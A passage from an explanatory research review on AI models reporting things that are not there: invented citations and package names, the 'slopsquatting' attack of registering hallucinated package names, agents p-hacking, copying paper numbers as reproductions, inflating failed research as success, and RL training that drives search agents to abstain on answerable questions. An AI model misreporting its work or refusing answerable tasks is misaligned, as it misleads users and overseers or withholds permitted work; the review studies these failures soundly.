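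This design would be easy to extend to absent literature. Systematic reviews sometimes report that no study met their criteria, after a documented search of several databases. A tester could take the questions from such reviews, check that nobody has published a suitable study since, and match each with a similar question that does have studies. Asking the model for "any studies" in half the cases and "ten studies" in the other half would also measure the effect of requesting a specific number.

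### How researchers establish that a reference does not exist

Invented references also reach published papers, but counting them there requires a way to show that a cited work doesn't exist. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from three collections of preprints (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and from PubMed Central, a collection of journal articles. They narrowed the references down in five steps:

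1. They looked up each title in an index built from two large databases, allowing for small differences in spelling. This matched 95.1% of the references.
2. A language model removed unmatched items that were probably not academic works, such as websites, which left 2.33% unmatched.
3. Software extracted the remaining titles again, more carefully, and repeated the search. This left 1.54%.
4. They looked for the remaining titles in Google Scholar, which covers more sources. They accepted a reference if they found a matching record or if several papers had cited the same title.
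5. They subtracted the rate of unmatched references from before language models came into wide use.

The last step is necessary because an unmatched reference isn't necessarily invented. After the third step, 1.54% of references were still unmatched, which would be about 1.7 million of the 111 million. The unmatched rate was stable until ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and then rose. Zhao and colleagues attribute only the rise to language models. By August 2025, that rise had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central.

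From this they estimate that papers in the four collections contained 146,932 invented references in 2025, assuming that the trend up to August continued for the rest of the year. Nearly two thirds of the August figure comes from PubMed Central, where they examined a 10% sample. The method also can't identify which references are invented, because it only estimates how many more are unmatched than before.

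Subtracting the old rate works only if ordinary errors stayed as common as before. If databases had become slower to add new papers, for example, some of the rise would not be due to language models. Zhao and colleagues ran several checks and got similar results. They also found more unmatched references in fields and papers whose writing showed more signs of AI use.

#### False alarms about real papers

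Xu and colleagues show how often a failed lookup wrongly suggests that a reference doesn't exist. Their software checked 2.2 million references in papers from eight computer science conferences and flagged 2,530 that it couldn't match. Sixteen research assistants then spent about a month checking the flagged references by hand.

| What the flagged reference was | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A real publication | 1,301 | 51.4% |
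| A website or other non-academic source | 490 | 19.4% |
| A real publication cited with seriously wrong details | 136 | 5.4% |
| Impossible to trace | 603 | 23.8% |

Fewer than a quarter of the flagged references were therefore untraceable, even though the software had already searched academic databases and the web. Searching more sources helps. *CiteCheck* (2026) describes a reference checker that became noticeably less accurate without web search, because scholarly databases miss some real papers.

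Language models are bad at telling whether a paper exists. Xu and colleagues gave 13 models 50 real and 50 invalid references, one at a time, with online search turned on. On average, the models correctly labelled only 30% of the real references and 46% of the invalid ones. They may have done worse than guessing because the real references came from the conference papers and some were hard to find.

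Sometimes a person can settle whether a cited work exists by checking a complete source. A 2022 paper cited an article supposedly presented at a 2021 conference, so Xu and colleagues checked the full conference proceedings and confirmed that it wasn't there. Retraction Watch, a news site that covers problems in scientific publishing, describes a librarian who did the same with journal issues. She found different articles where the cited ones should have been, and 12 of the paper's 14 references turned out not to exist.

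A database record doesn't prove that a paper exists, because Google Scholar creates entries for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists. Tay's *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* describes one such entry that had collected 43 citations although the work didn't exist. The fourth step of Zhao and colleagues' method would probably accept a reference like that as real, so the method can also miss invented references. Copying errors and untraceable references existed before ChatGPT, which is another reason to subtract the earlier rate.

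### How many get past editors

arXiv's moderators reject some papers before they appear, but they don't systematically check references. Zhao and colleagues examined 30,981 rejected manuscripts and found that the rate of invented references was 4.5 times as high as in accepted ones. Even so, they estimate that 78.8% of invented references passed moderation, because arXiv accepts far more papers than it rejects.

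They also traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions, and report that 85.3% of the invented references were still there. Some of those unmatched references were probably real works that the search had missed, and authors had no reason to remove them, so the share of invented references that remained could be lower.

A separate audit suggests a much smaller problem. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), Topaz and colleagues found that one in 458 biomedical papers from 2025, or about 0.2%, cited a paper that didn't exist. Zhao and colleagues found that the share of papers with at least one invented reference had risen by 2 to 23 percentage points, depending on the collection. Even the smallest increase is about nine times Topaz's figure. Topaz and colleagues tried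 to identify individual fabrications and may have missed many, while an estimate based on unmatched references may include other errors.

Both audits do show that the problem is growing quickly. Topaz and colleagues found an invented reference in one of every 2,828 papers in 2023 and one of every 277 in early 2026.

Neither audit shows which AI tools the authors used. Tay attributes almost all invented references to general chatbots that don't look papers up. Zhao and colleagues note that the steepest growth began in mid-2024, and suggest that AI search tools and research assistants contributed to it. More people were also using AI by then, so the timing doesn't show whether lookup tools reduce or increase invented references.

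### Software packages that nobody has written

A package is a bundle of code that a programmer can install with a single command. Python packages usually come from a registry called PyPI, and JavaScript packages from npm. Unlike a database of papers, a registry is the definitive list of what exists, because a programmer can't install a package from PyPI if it isn't there. Failing to find a name in the registry is therefore very strong evidence that the package doesn't exist.

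The first large study of invented packages was *We Have a Package for You!* (2025) by Spracklen and colleagues, who generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models from 2023 and 2024. On average, 5.2% of the package references from commercial models and 21.7% of those from open models were to packages that didn't exist. The models invented 205,474 different package names.

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) repeated the study with five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek V3.2, and updated the results in November. The models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of their package references. These rates are similar to those of the better commercial models in 2024, but DeepSeek, the only open model in the group, was no longer much worse than the others. The models had no search tools, so an agent that looks up packages before recommending them might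 do better.

Churilov's corrections show that even a registry lookup can go wrong. Earlier versions of the study used an old list of packages, which made 161 real names look invented. They also counted as invented 54 names that were correct in code but differed from the package's name. For example, Python code imports the package PyYAML as `yaml`. Correcting these and other errors lowered the rates by about a fifth.

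For the new version, Churilov queried the live registries in two ways, then repeated both at least 12 hours later. He counted a name as absent only if all four queries reported that it wasn't there, and counted errors and time-outs as "unknown".

The request also affects how often models invent packages. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) found invented names in 0 to 10% of responses to routine coding prompts and 40 to 73% of responses to prompts designed to elicit them.

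#### When someone registers an invented name

An attacker can look for names that models often invent and register harmful packages under them. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation with naming this attack "slopsquatting". PyPI and npm don't review a first upload, so anyone with an email address can try it.

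All five models Churilov tested invented the same 104 package names. An attacker who registered one of these names could reach users of several companies' models. Agreement between models can also be misleading evidence that a package exists, although it worked well for citations. About half of the shared names differ from a real package's name by a single character, so the models may have learned the same mistakes from similar training text.

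So far, people have registered few of the package names that models invent. Of the 2,282 names that Churilov's models invented, people registered 25 within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Some of the others may be harmless, since researchers and defenders also reserve names. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously been used for malware.

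Once someone registers an invented name, a lookup will find a package. The agent would then mistake that package for the one the user needs. Raj and Sahu found that half of the names they flagged already belonged to registered packages, which they describe as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. Their detector therefore also considers details about the package.

The same problem limits *PackMonitor* (2026), a system that prevents a model from writing the name of a package that doesn't exist. If no suitable package exists, the model might name a real but unsuitable one instead of reporting that there is none.

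### What the evidence says about each view

Invented citations partly support the view that the problem comes from requests that assume there is something to find. A demand for a fixed number of papers pushes a model to keep going after it runs out of good ones, which closely fits Di Febo and colleagues' long lists. But the request explains why a model keeps adding references better than it explains why they are false. It doesn't account for why models recall famous papers better than obscure ones, or why their error rates differ so much under the same prompt.

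The evidence also supports giving models better tools. Szeider's comparison is particularly clear because it kept the same model and papers and changed only the search and the way references were written. GPT-5-nano's repeated links suggest that poor tools aren't the only cause, and that some models lack the ability to use the search results they get.

The citation studies provide little evidence on whether right-or-wrong scoring teaches models to guess, because none of them changed how a model was trained. In Naser's audit, GPT-5-mini gave fewer than half as many citations as the older GPT-4o-mini, and a much smaller share of its citations had no match. OpenAI may have trained the newer model to stop when it is uncertain, but the model could also have memorized more papers.

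People who worry more about a wrong "nothing found" can point to the real papers that checkers failed to find. An author can usually fix an invented reference before publication, but a false accusation of inventing one could damage a career. In Xu and colleagues' study, about seven in ten flagged references were to a real publication or a legitimate source such as a website, so an editor who sees such a flag should ask the author for a copy of the cited work rather than reject the paper.

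## Whether models know that nothing was found and say otherwise

When a model reports finding something that isn't there, it may have made an error, such as mistaking a near match for the target. Or it may have misreported, meaning that it had the information that nothing was there but gave an answer that contradicted it. Showing that the answer is false doesn't establish which happened, just as an editor who discovers that a cited work doesn't exist may not learn whether the author knew.

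The remedy depends on which of these happened. If the coding assistant misread the function that closes idle database connections, it needs to get better at reading code. If it understood the function and presented it as the session timeout anyway, its trainers need to change how it reports what it finds. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) makes a similar distinction for data analysis, between failing to identify the truth and letting something other than the evidence shape the conclusion.

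### What would count as evidence

Here, a model "knows" something if the information shows up somewhere other than in its answer, whether or not the model is conscious.

| Where to look | Points to an error | Points to a misreport |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | It treats the near match as the real thing | It notes that nothing turned up, but the answer reports a find |
| Internal activity | There is no trace of the right answer | The right answer is readable inside the model while it writes a wrong one |
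| A direct question, such as "Did the search work?" | The model gives the same wrong account | The model admits the failure |
| Different stakes, same evidence | False finds are equally common | False finds become more common when someone wants a find |

Written reasoning is the easiest of these to check. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes wrote that a bug was already fixed and edited the code anyway. But reasoning can also hide a mismatch between what a model found and what it did. Search-R1 described passages that no search had returned, so someone reading its reasoning would take its wrong answers for honest mistakes.

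Direct questions have a different weakness, which is that they may prompt a check the model would otherwise have skipped. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave far fewer dishonest replies when Sethi and colleagues made it first state whether a lookup had failed. It could apparently recognise most of the failures, but it may not have done so until it was asked.

### Missing images and missing data

When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it described a test based on CharXiv, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers. After OpenAI removed the images, its earlier model o3 gave confident answers about the missing charts 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

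A failed search usually returns something that a model could misread, but here there was no image at all. That makes an ordinary misreading less likely, and OpenAI presented the result as a matter of honesty. However, a question about a chart often implies a lot about what the chart contains, so a model trained on thousands of such questions might give a typical answer without noticing that the image is missing. Asking o3 how many images it had received would help show whether it had noticed. The 86.7% alone can't show this, and neither can the improvement, because OpenAI may have taught GPT-5 either to notice missing images or to admit that they are missing.

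A test with missing research data gives better evidence, because it first established that the agents could recognise when material was missing. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, gave two agents the data and code behind 54 published papers and asked them to reproduce 221 results. Ten of these lacked necessary data or code, so the right answer was that they could not be reproduced from the material supplied. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, and Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, recognised all ten in each of three attempts.

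The researchers then gave the agents the original paper, which contained the expected numbers. Claude Code now got only 19 of 30 attempts at the impossible tasks right (63.3%), and Codex got 27 of 30 (90.0%). In the other attempts, the agents tended to copy the number from the paper instead of reporting that they couldn't reproduce it. Having the paper slightly improved their accuracy across all 221 tasks, so it had not simply confused them.

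This looks like misreporting, since the agents could identify the missing data and the paper didn't supply it. A more innocent explanation is that an agent that could see the number may never have discovered that the data was missing. Even then, it would have presented a copied number as a reproduction. Only the logs of the 14 failed attempts could show in how many of them the agent had already noticed that the data was missing.

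### A true answer inside the model

Researchers can sometimes look for the right answer in the model's internal activity. Davide and Collovà did this in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) with Minerva-7B, a small model trained mainly on Italian and English text. They took 25 facts and wrote a false version of each in five ways. Some prompts asserted the falsehood, for example by citing an invented source or claiming that everyone agreed. Others presupposed it, for example by asking how many inhabitants "London, capital of France" has.

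Minerva accepted 18 of the 25 falsehoods when the prompt presupposed them, but only one to four of the 25 in each of the other versions. Davide and Collovà conclude that the model corrects a falsehood when someone asks for the truth and accepts it when the question is about something else. They also say the question was the same in all five versions, which doesn't fit their London example. So the difference may come partly from what the prompts asked, not just from how they introduced the falsehood.

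They read the model's internal activity with a "Jacobian lens", which converts a layer's state into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. They counted the true answer as readable if it ranked among the top ten of about 51,000 tokens in the later layers. By this standard, it was readable in 25 of the 29 wrong answers, including all 18 with a presupposed falsehood, but it ranked first in only five of the 29.

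A high rank is weaker evidence of knowledge than it seems, because a prompt that mentions France and a capital will tend to raise the rank of "Paris" whether or not the model has compared the claim with the truth. Davide and Collovà therefore also removed the part of the internal state that corresponds to the false word. This corrected 11 of the 25 answers and made three worse, while removing a random part of the same size corrected none. The true answer was evidently available to the model. But blocking one word forces the model to write another, and the true one may have been the next most likely, so the experiment doesn't show that Minerva had judged the claim to be false.

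One small model is enough to show that a wrong answer doesn't prove ignorance, but not how often larger models suppress what they have stored. All 25 facts were also well known enough for the answer to be a single token. Searches for missing things are harder to study this way, because a lens can be used to look for a word like "Paris", but "none of these ten passages describes a session timeout" is a conclusion from a comparison and may not correspond to any one word.

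"Where is the function that ends idle sessions?" presupposes that the function exists, just as the London question presupposes a capital. The result suggests an easy precaution, which is to ask first whether the application has such a function. This might bring out an answer that the model would otherwise not give, although Davide and Collovà did not test questions about code.

### When the data show no effect

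In data analysis, a null result is a finding of no clear effect, for example that a higher minimum wage made no detectable difference to employment. An agent that runs such an analysis has seen the result, so reporting an effect anyway is harder to excuse than misreading a passage.

Researchers rarely highlight null results. *It must be very hard to publish null results* (Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock, 2026) examined about 100,000 political science journal articles. Fewer than 2% of those that used statistics reported only null findings in their abstracts. Models trained on such papers have few null reports to imitate, though nobody has shown that this affects how they analyse data.

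Most fields judge a result by its p-value, the probability of getting a result at least as extreme if there were no effect. By convention, a result with a p-value of 0.05 or less is "significant". One test in twenty will then be significant by chance when there is nothing to find. P-hacking means trying different analyses and reporting one that comes out significant. With k independent tests and no real effect, the probability of at least one significant result is

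1 − 0.95^k,

which is 23% for five tests and 64% for twenty. Every number in the resulting report can be correct. The reader is misled because the report leaves out the other tests.

#### Asking an agent for significance

Asher and colleagues tested directly whether agents report an effect when they know they found none, in *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?* (2026). As Balani and Panda (2026) explain in *Reporting Under Pressure*, the two agents analysed data from four published political science studies that had found little or no effect. The agents' estimates stayed stable both when the request was neutral and when the user asked outright for a significant result, which the agents refused to produce on the grounds that it would be scientific misconduct.

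The agents did not refuse a third wording of the prompt, which described the task as reporting uncertainty. They searched systematically through different versions of the analysis, and their estimates grew most in studies that left them the most choices. The refusals show that the agents could recognise p-hacking under its usual description, but they did much the same thing under this one, perhaps because it sounded legitimate. Such a search can be legitimate if the agent labels the largest estimate as the top of a range, but it becomes a false find when someone presents that estimate as the result.

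Newer agents report false findings with less encouragement. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave four of them simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". The agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time, compared with the 5% expected from a single test. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate, and GPT-6.1-Sol's was 88%. An analyst would have to run about 15 independent tests and report only the best to reach 54%, and about 76 to reach 98%.

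Gunsilius and colleagues also measured this selection without relying on the agent's own account. They reset the agent and reran it with the same prompt on different parts of the data. They then took how often it chose its original analysis when that analysis gave a favourable result, and divided this by how often it chose that analysis overall. This ratio, λ, is 1 if the choice doesn't depend on the results. By Bayes' rule, the corrected p-value is the reported one multiplied by λ, so a p-value of 0.03 with a λ of 2 becomes 0.06 and is no longer significant.

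On data from a well-known minimum-wage study, GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its analysis when that analysis looked favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the same analysis every time. On data about immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its search, but it still chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. Its reasoning suggests good faith. Neither "error" nor "misreport" describes this kind of selection well, because the agent calculated correctly and may have had no information about its own bias.

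#### The same numbers with a different conclusion

Other agents get the same numbers but report a different conclusion. In one experiment in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), the prompt told agents to choose, among defensible approaches, the result that best matched a hypothesis. Claude Code's estimates hardly changed over 20 runs, but its conclusions switched almost completely to supporting the hypothesis. Codex was barely affected. Claude Code's shift is very clear evidence of misreporting, because the estimates can't explain it. But Claude Code was following an instruction, so the user would not have been deceived, though a later reader of the report might be.

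Balani and Panda tested what happens when a model can't run more analyses. They gave one model a fixed summary of results, varied the instructions, and collected 30 responses for each combination. The table shows how often another language model judged that the response had drawn a wrong conclusion from the data.

| What the data showed | Neutral request | Told to search for significance | Told to be brutally critical |
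|---|---|---|---|
| A real effect | 0% | 3% | 97% |
| An apparent effect with another explanation | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A clear null result | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Too little data to tell | 3% | 100% | 70% |

The model never claimed an effect from the clear null result, even when told to look for one, but its tone became more positive or negative than the data justified in 90% of those responses. Most of the responses behind the 100% in the last row also declined to claim an effect, but they called the result a credible null when the study was too small to show that.

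This suggests that p-hacking by agents depends largely on having analyses to choose from. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents running Sonnet 4.6 opposing beliefs about whether immigration reduces support for welfare, and told them all to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models in ten rounds and picked one to report. The two groups' results were nearly identical in the first round and drifted apart over the next nine, and the final choice widened the gap. The agents still reached opposing conclusions when Miao and colleagues shuffled the data so that immigration had no connection with welfare attitudes.

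The agents' reasoning shows how this could happen without any agent lying. Two agents got almost the same negative estimate. One took it as evidence that immigration lowers support, while the other attributed it to differences between countries and adjusted for them. An outside reviewer could defend either step. Another AI system reviewed 160 reported analyses on four questions for serious errors in method, and 137 passed.

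### Agents that run whole research projects

Agents that carry out entire projects have more opportunities to hide a null result, and the evidence on whether they do is mixed. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) tried to take four machine-learning ideas from proposal to finished paper with as little human help as possible. Gemini 2.5 Pro did most of the planning and evaluation, and Claude Code ran the experiments and wrote the text. Three of the four attempts failed.

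The models consistently reported success despite clear failures, and inflated modest results into claims such as having written the first paper in a field. Trehan and Chopra trace part of this to how the agents passed on information. The agent that evaluated an experiment read the summary written during the run instead of the raw logs. If the summary was too optimistic, the evaluating agent was wrong to trust it, but any misreporting happened earlier, when the summary was written. A system can therefore produce a false claim even if the agent that makes it has never seen the evidence against it.

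Trehan and Chopra suspect that the underlying cause is training models to please people, but they did not test this. They observed the failures informally in four projects and did not count them. The one project that succeeded produced a paper whose main contribution was a negative result. The system could therefore report one, although the researchers had to tone down some of the claims.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly the opposite. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and thousands of dollars to answer two research questions from unpublished papers. They started with ambitious claims, but dropped them and reported negative results when the experiments failed. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make a better story. Seven of eleven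 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected p-hacking or cherry-picking. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol also ended in a negative finding.

In five cases, one of the system's subagents invented or misstated results. The main agent, which had instructions to double-check its subagents' work, caught all five before they reached the paper.

One agent was looking for a way to detect when new data differ from the data a model was built for. It tried a handful of signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and argued that no such signal could exist. The author who reviewed the paper called this "a huge leap". The agent's own AI reviewer had already objected that the failure of six hand-designed measures did not show that every measure would fail, but the agent submitted the paper with the overstated claim anyway. It reported its failed experiments honestly, but it made the same error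 as a search agent that fails to find something and reports that it does not exist.

#### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

A larger sample of agent-written papers suggests that agents invent numbers less often than they misattribute real ones. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) checked 256 numerical claims from 18 papers against the files the agents had produced. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in those files but came from a different experiment, measure or run. Searching the files for the number alone accepted 87 to 95% of these misattributed numbers.

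An agent that takes a number from the wrong file may do so by mistake or on purpose. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite another study in which agents ran many nearly identical experiments, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned the selection only in passing or not at all. These cases are misreports because the agents' transcripts showed that they knew what they were doing, which the file alone wouldn't have revealed.

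### Why the studies disagree

Better models may partly explain the contrast between Trehan and Chopra's agents, which ran on models from 2025, and those that Kirgis and colleagues tested. They can't be the whole explanation, because the agents that found significant effects in data that had none were newer than both groups.

The request probably matters more. Asking for "one compelling, defensible finding" makes a null result look like a poor answer, while a research question can have a negative answer. Kirgis and colleagues also required a paper and gave the agents no option to abstain, so once the first ideas had failed, a negative-results paper was the easiest way to finish. Some of the collaborators thought that settling on one so early was a kind of reward hacking, or gaming of the task. On that reading, the agents in both studies did what would complete the assignment, and they behaved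 differently because they had different assignments.

The two studies also differed in how work was checked. In the Kirgis study, the main agent had instructions to verify its subagents' work, and other AI systems reviewed its drafts many times. In Trehan and Chopra's system, the evaluating agent relied on optimistic summaries. This difference could explain why invented results survived in one case and not in the other, whatever the models "knew".

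The studies also looked for different things. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs, which can reveal an agent that contradicts its own results. Logs are less likely to reveal an agent that would have chosen a different analysis if the numbers had come out differently, because each step can look reasonable on its own. Replaying the agent on altered data can detect this. Nobody appears to have replayed the long research projects, probably because each one takes days and costs thousands of dollars. The absence of visible p-hacking in their logs is therefore weaker evidence of honesty than it would be for a short analysis that someone had rerun a hundred times.

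## Whether training can reward null reports without teaching silence

Developers can try to eliminate false finds, whether they are errors or misreports, by giving a model points for declining to answer. But declining takes much less work than searching, because the coding assistant only has to write one sentence instead of writing good queries, reading the results and recognising the right code. If declining reliably earns points while most searches earn none, the model may learn to decline every time, even when the function exists.

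Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the RA-F1 score, ran into this problem when they trained search agents, and designed AWA-RL (abstention-aware reinforcement learning) to avoid it.

### How a small reward led to constant abstention

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer earned 0, and "not enough information" earned a reward that was fixed within each run but varied between runs. Some runs started from the original model, and others from a copy that had first been trained to imitate 5,000 successful searches by a larger model.

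| Reward for abstaining | Original model: abstained | Original model: right | Copy: abstained | Copy: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7% | 49.3% | 1.2% | 55.2% |
| 0.05 | 99.9% | 0.0% | – | – |
| 0.2 | 92.1% | 0.0% | 23.9% | 48.8% |
| 0.8 | – | – | 44.1% | 42.6% |

Every test question had an answer, so a good agent would have abstained only when its search had failed. A reward of just 0.05 for abstaining made the original model abstain almost every time. The copy that could already search didn't do this, but it gave fewer right answers as the reward increased.

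Adding unanswerable questions to the training data was no more reliable. When they made up 30% of the data, the original model abstained on 52% of the test questions, and its accuracy fell from 47% to 31%. The copy abstained on only 1.8%. Before reinforcement learning it had abstained on none of the test questions, so it may rarely have abstained during training, and a reward can only reinforce behavior that occurs. With the fixed reward, it could at least earn points for abstaining on any question, rather than only on the 30% that were unanswerable.

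### Why the size of a reward can cancel out

In theory, a reward of 0.05 should discourage only answers with less than a 5% chance of being right. Its effect was much larger, probably because of a step in GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the training method that Zhang and colleagues used. The model attempts each question several times, and GRPO makes attempts more likely if their reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below. Standard GRPO also divides each reward's difference from the average by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are.

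Yang and colleagues proved that this division can make the size of a penalty irrelevant. Suppose a model attempts an answerable question eight times, abstains twice for a reward of 0, and gives six wrong answers for −λ each. The average reward is −0.75λ, so an abstention is 0.75λ above it and a wrong answer is 0.25λ below it. The standard deviation is 0.433λ. Dividing by it removes λ:

0.75λ / 0.433λ = +1.73 and −0.25λ / 0.433λ = −0.58.

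| Penalty λ | Abstention, before dividing | Wrong answer, before dividing | Abstention, after dividing | Wrong answer, after dividing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.075 | −0.025 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1 | +0.75 | −0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 10 | +7.5 | −2.5 | +1.73 | −0.58 |

A small penalty meant to encourage a little caution therefore pushes a model towards abstaining as strongly as a large penalty does.

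The penalty λ cancels out only if no attempt in the group was right. If one of the six wrong answers had been right, the average reward would be +0.06 with λ = 0.1 and −0.5 with λ = 1. Training would then discourage abstention under the small penalty and encourage it under the large one, as it should. But on hard questions, many groups contain no right answer. When Yang and colleagues used standard GRPO with λ = 0.1, the agent was abstaining on 61 to 79% of answerable questions within 50 training steps. They fixed this by subtracting the average reward without dividing by the standard deviation.

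The same arithmetic applies to a positive reward for abstaining. In Zhang and colleagues' training, the model attempted each question 16 times. If 15 attempts fail and one abstains, the abstention gets +3.87 whether the reward is 0.05 or 0.5. A model that can't yet search well will often get no right answer in 16 attempts, so early training would push it hard towards abstaining. Once it nearly always abstains, it has few successful searches to learn from. Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits their results, because the copy that could already search would have had at least one right answer on more questions.

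*TruthRL* (2025) trained models with GRPO, which compares a group of answers to the same question, and gave rewards of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Abstention rose steadily in groups without a right answer and fell in groups with at least one. The models kept abstaining at a meaningful rate, whereas abstention quickly dropped to almost zero when the reward depended only on whether the answer was right.

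### Tying the reward to past success

AWA-RL varies the reward for abstaining from question to question. Before the main training, Zhang and colleagues measure how often an agent without this reward answers each question correctly. If that share is p, the starting reward for abstaining is

1 − p^γ,

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that they call the "courage" factor. An attempt still earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, so its average reward is p.

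If the model used to get a question right 30% of the time, an attempt earns 0.3 on average. Abstaining earns 0.7 with γ = 1, so the model does better to abstain. With γ = 0.2, abstaining earns only about 0.21, so it does better to try. The break-even point is a 50% chance of success with γ = 1 and about 25% with γ = 0.2.

Zhang and colleagues justify the formula differently, by comparing p^γ with 1 − p^γ. Because they never let p fall below 0.05, p^γ is always the larger of the two when γ = 0.2, so by that comparison the agent should attempt every question. It abstained on 19% of the test questions at that setting, which is easier to explain if an attempt is worth p.

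The reward then changes with the model's behaviour during training. If the model abstains more often than the starting rewards imply it should, the reward for abstaining falls and can become negative. Suppose the expected rate is 20% and the model abstains on 60% of a batch. The reward of 0.21 becomes −0.39, and abstaining is now worse than a wrong answer. If the model abstains on only 10%, the reward rises to 0.61. (Zhang and colleagues smooth the rate over several batches, so real changes are more gradual.)

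This correction may account for much of the method's effect. In a group with no right answer, dividing by the standard deviation leaves only the sign of the reward. The starting reward is always positive, so only the correction can make it negative and push the model back towards searching. The main experiments always use both parts, so they can't show how much each contributes.

The table shows the results for the copy that had first imitated successful searches.

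| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for abstaining | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% | 0.559 |
| Fixed reward of 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% | 0.649 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% | 0.662 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 1 | 45.8% | 15.9% | 38.3% | 0.738 |

With γ = 0.2, precision rose from 0.559 to 0.662 and accuracy fell from 0.552 to 0.529. Out of 1,000 questions, the agent gave about 157 fewer wrong answers and 23 fewer right ones. The fixed reward of 0.2 prevented about as many wrong answers but led to 64 fewer right ones, so varying the reward by question helped.

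Starting from the original model was even riskier. With γ = 1, precision was 0.475, lower than the 0.500 without any reward for abstaining. The generous reward seems to have kept the model from learning to search, so it abstained on 36% of the questions and was wrong more often than right on the rest.

### Training with the evidence present and absent

EchoSpec, Yang and colleagues' method, rewards abstention only when the evidence is missing. Each training question comes with several versions of the Wikipedia collection. In one, the passage that answers the question is intact. In another, a rewritten passage gives a different answer, which becomes the right one. In a third, the passage is gone and the agent should abstain. Further versions add copies of the true passage, or up to eight passages that repeat a true or false claim in almost the same words, so the agent can't tell from their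 style which to believe.

Training had two stages. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, first wrote example searches using a hidden note that listed the articles leading to the answer. Yang and colleagues kept an example only if it reached the true source or, when the source was missing, abstained after at least three searches. They then removed the note, and the smaller model imitated the 3,582 examples they had kept.

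Reinforcement learning follows, with these rewards:

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Right answer, and the agent found the true source | 1 |
| Abstention when the evidence is missing | 1 |
| Right answer without finding the true source | 0.25 |
| Abstention when the evidence is there | 0 |
| Wrong answer | −0.1 |

The agent also gets a bonus for finding the source and the articles that lead to it, whether it then answers or abstains. The bonus therefore encourages searching without favouring either choice.

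The trained agents searched better. With eight false passages in the index, the agent built on Qwen2.5-7B found the true source in 26% of runs, compared with 7% for the original model. It also switched from a right answer to the false one about half as often. The gains were smaller when evidence was missing.

| Agent | Abstained, evidence deleted | Abstained, evidence intact |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1, with a prompt that allows abstention | 36.6% | 30.2% |
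| EchoSpec, Qwen2.5-7B | 37.6% | 27.8% |
| EchoSpec, Llama-3.1-8B | 52.5% | 25.0% |

The abstentions in the last column are called needless because the answer was in the collection, whether or not the agent found it. If evidence were missing for half of all questions, it would be missing for 68% of the Llama agent's abstentions and only 57% of the Qwen agent's. If it were missing for a tenth of questions, the answer would still be in the collection for four out of five of the Llama agent's abstentions.

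The Llama result is an improvement, since the original Llama abstained on only 5% of the deleted-evidence questions, but it comes from a single training run. The Qwen agent abstained on fewer of those questions than the original Qwen did. The original Qwen had abstained on nearly half of them, but it abstained almost as often when the evidence was available.

On seven standard sets of questions, the EchoSpec Llama agent had higher precision than a version trained with exact-match rewards (55% compared with 43%) but lower accuracy (37% compared with 42%). The exact-match version correctly answered about a fifth of the questions on which the EchoSpec agent abstained. Most of those abstentions therefore avoided a wrong answer, even though few of the questions were unanswerable.

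Much of the caution came from the examples. After imitation alone, the Qwen agent abstained on 33% of the deleted-evidence questions and was as precise as after the full training. Reinforcement learning mainly made it more resistant to repeated false claims. But the penalty also mattered. A run with λ = 0 abstained on 21% of the deleted-evidence questions, compared with 40% for a matching run with λ = 0.1.

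### When constant abstention pays

A large enough penalty for wrong answers can make always abstaining the best policy, even if training works perfectly. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained small models on logic puzzles, mathematics and medical exam questions, using separate models for different penalties. They used Dr.GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards.

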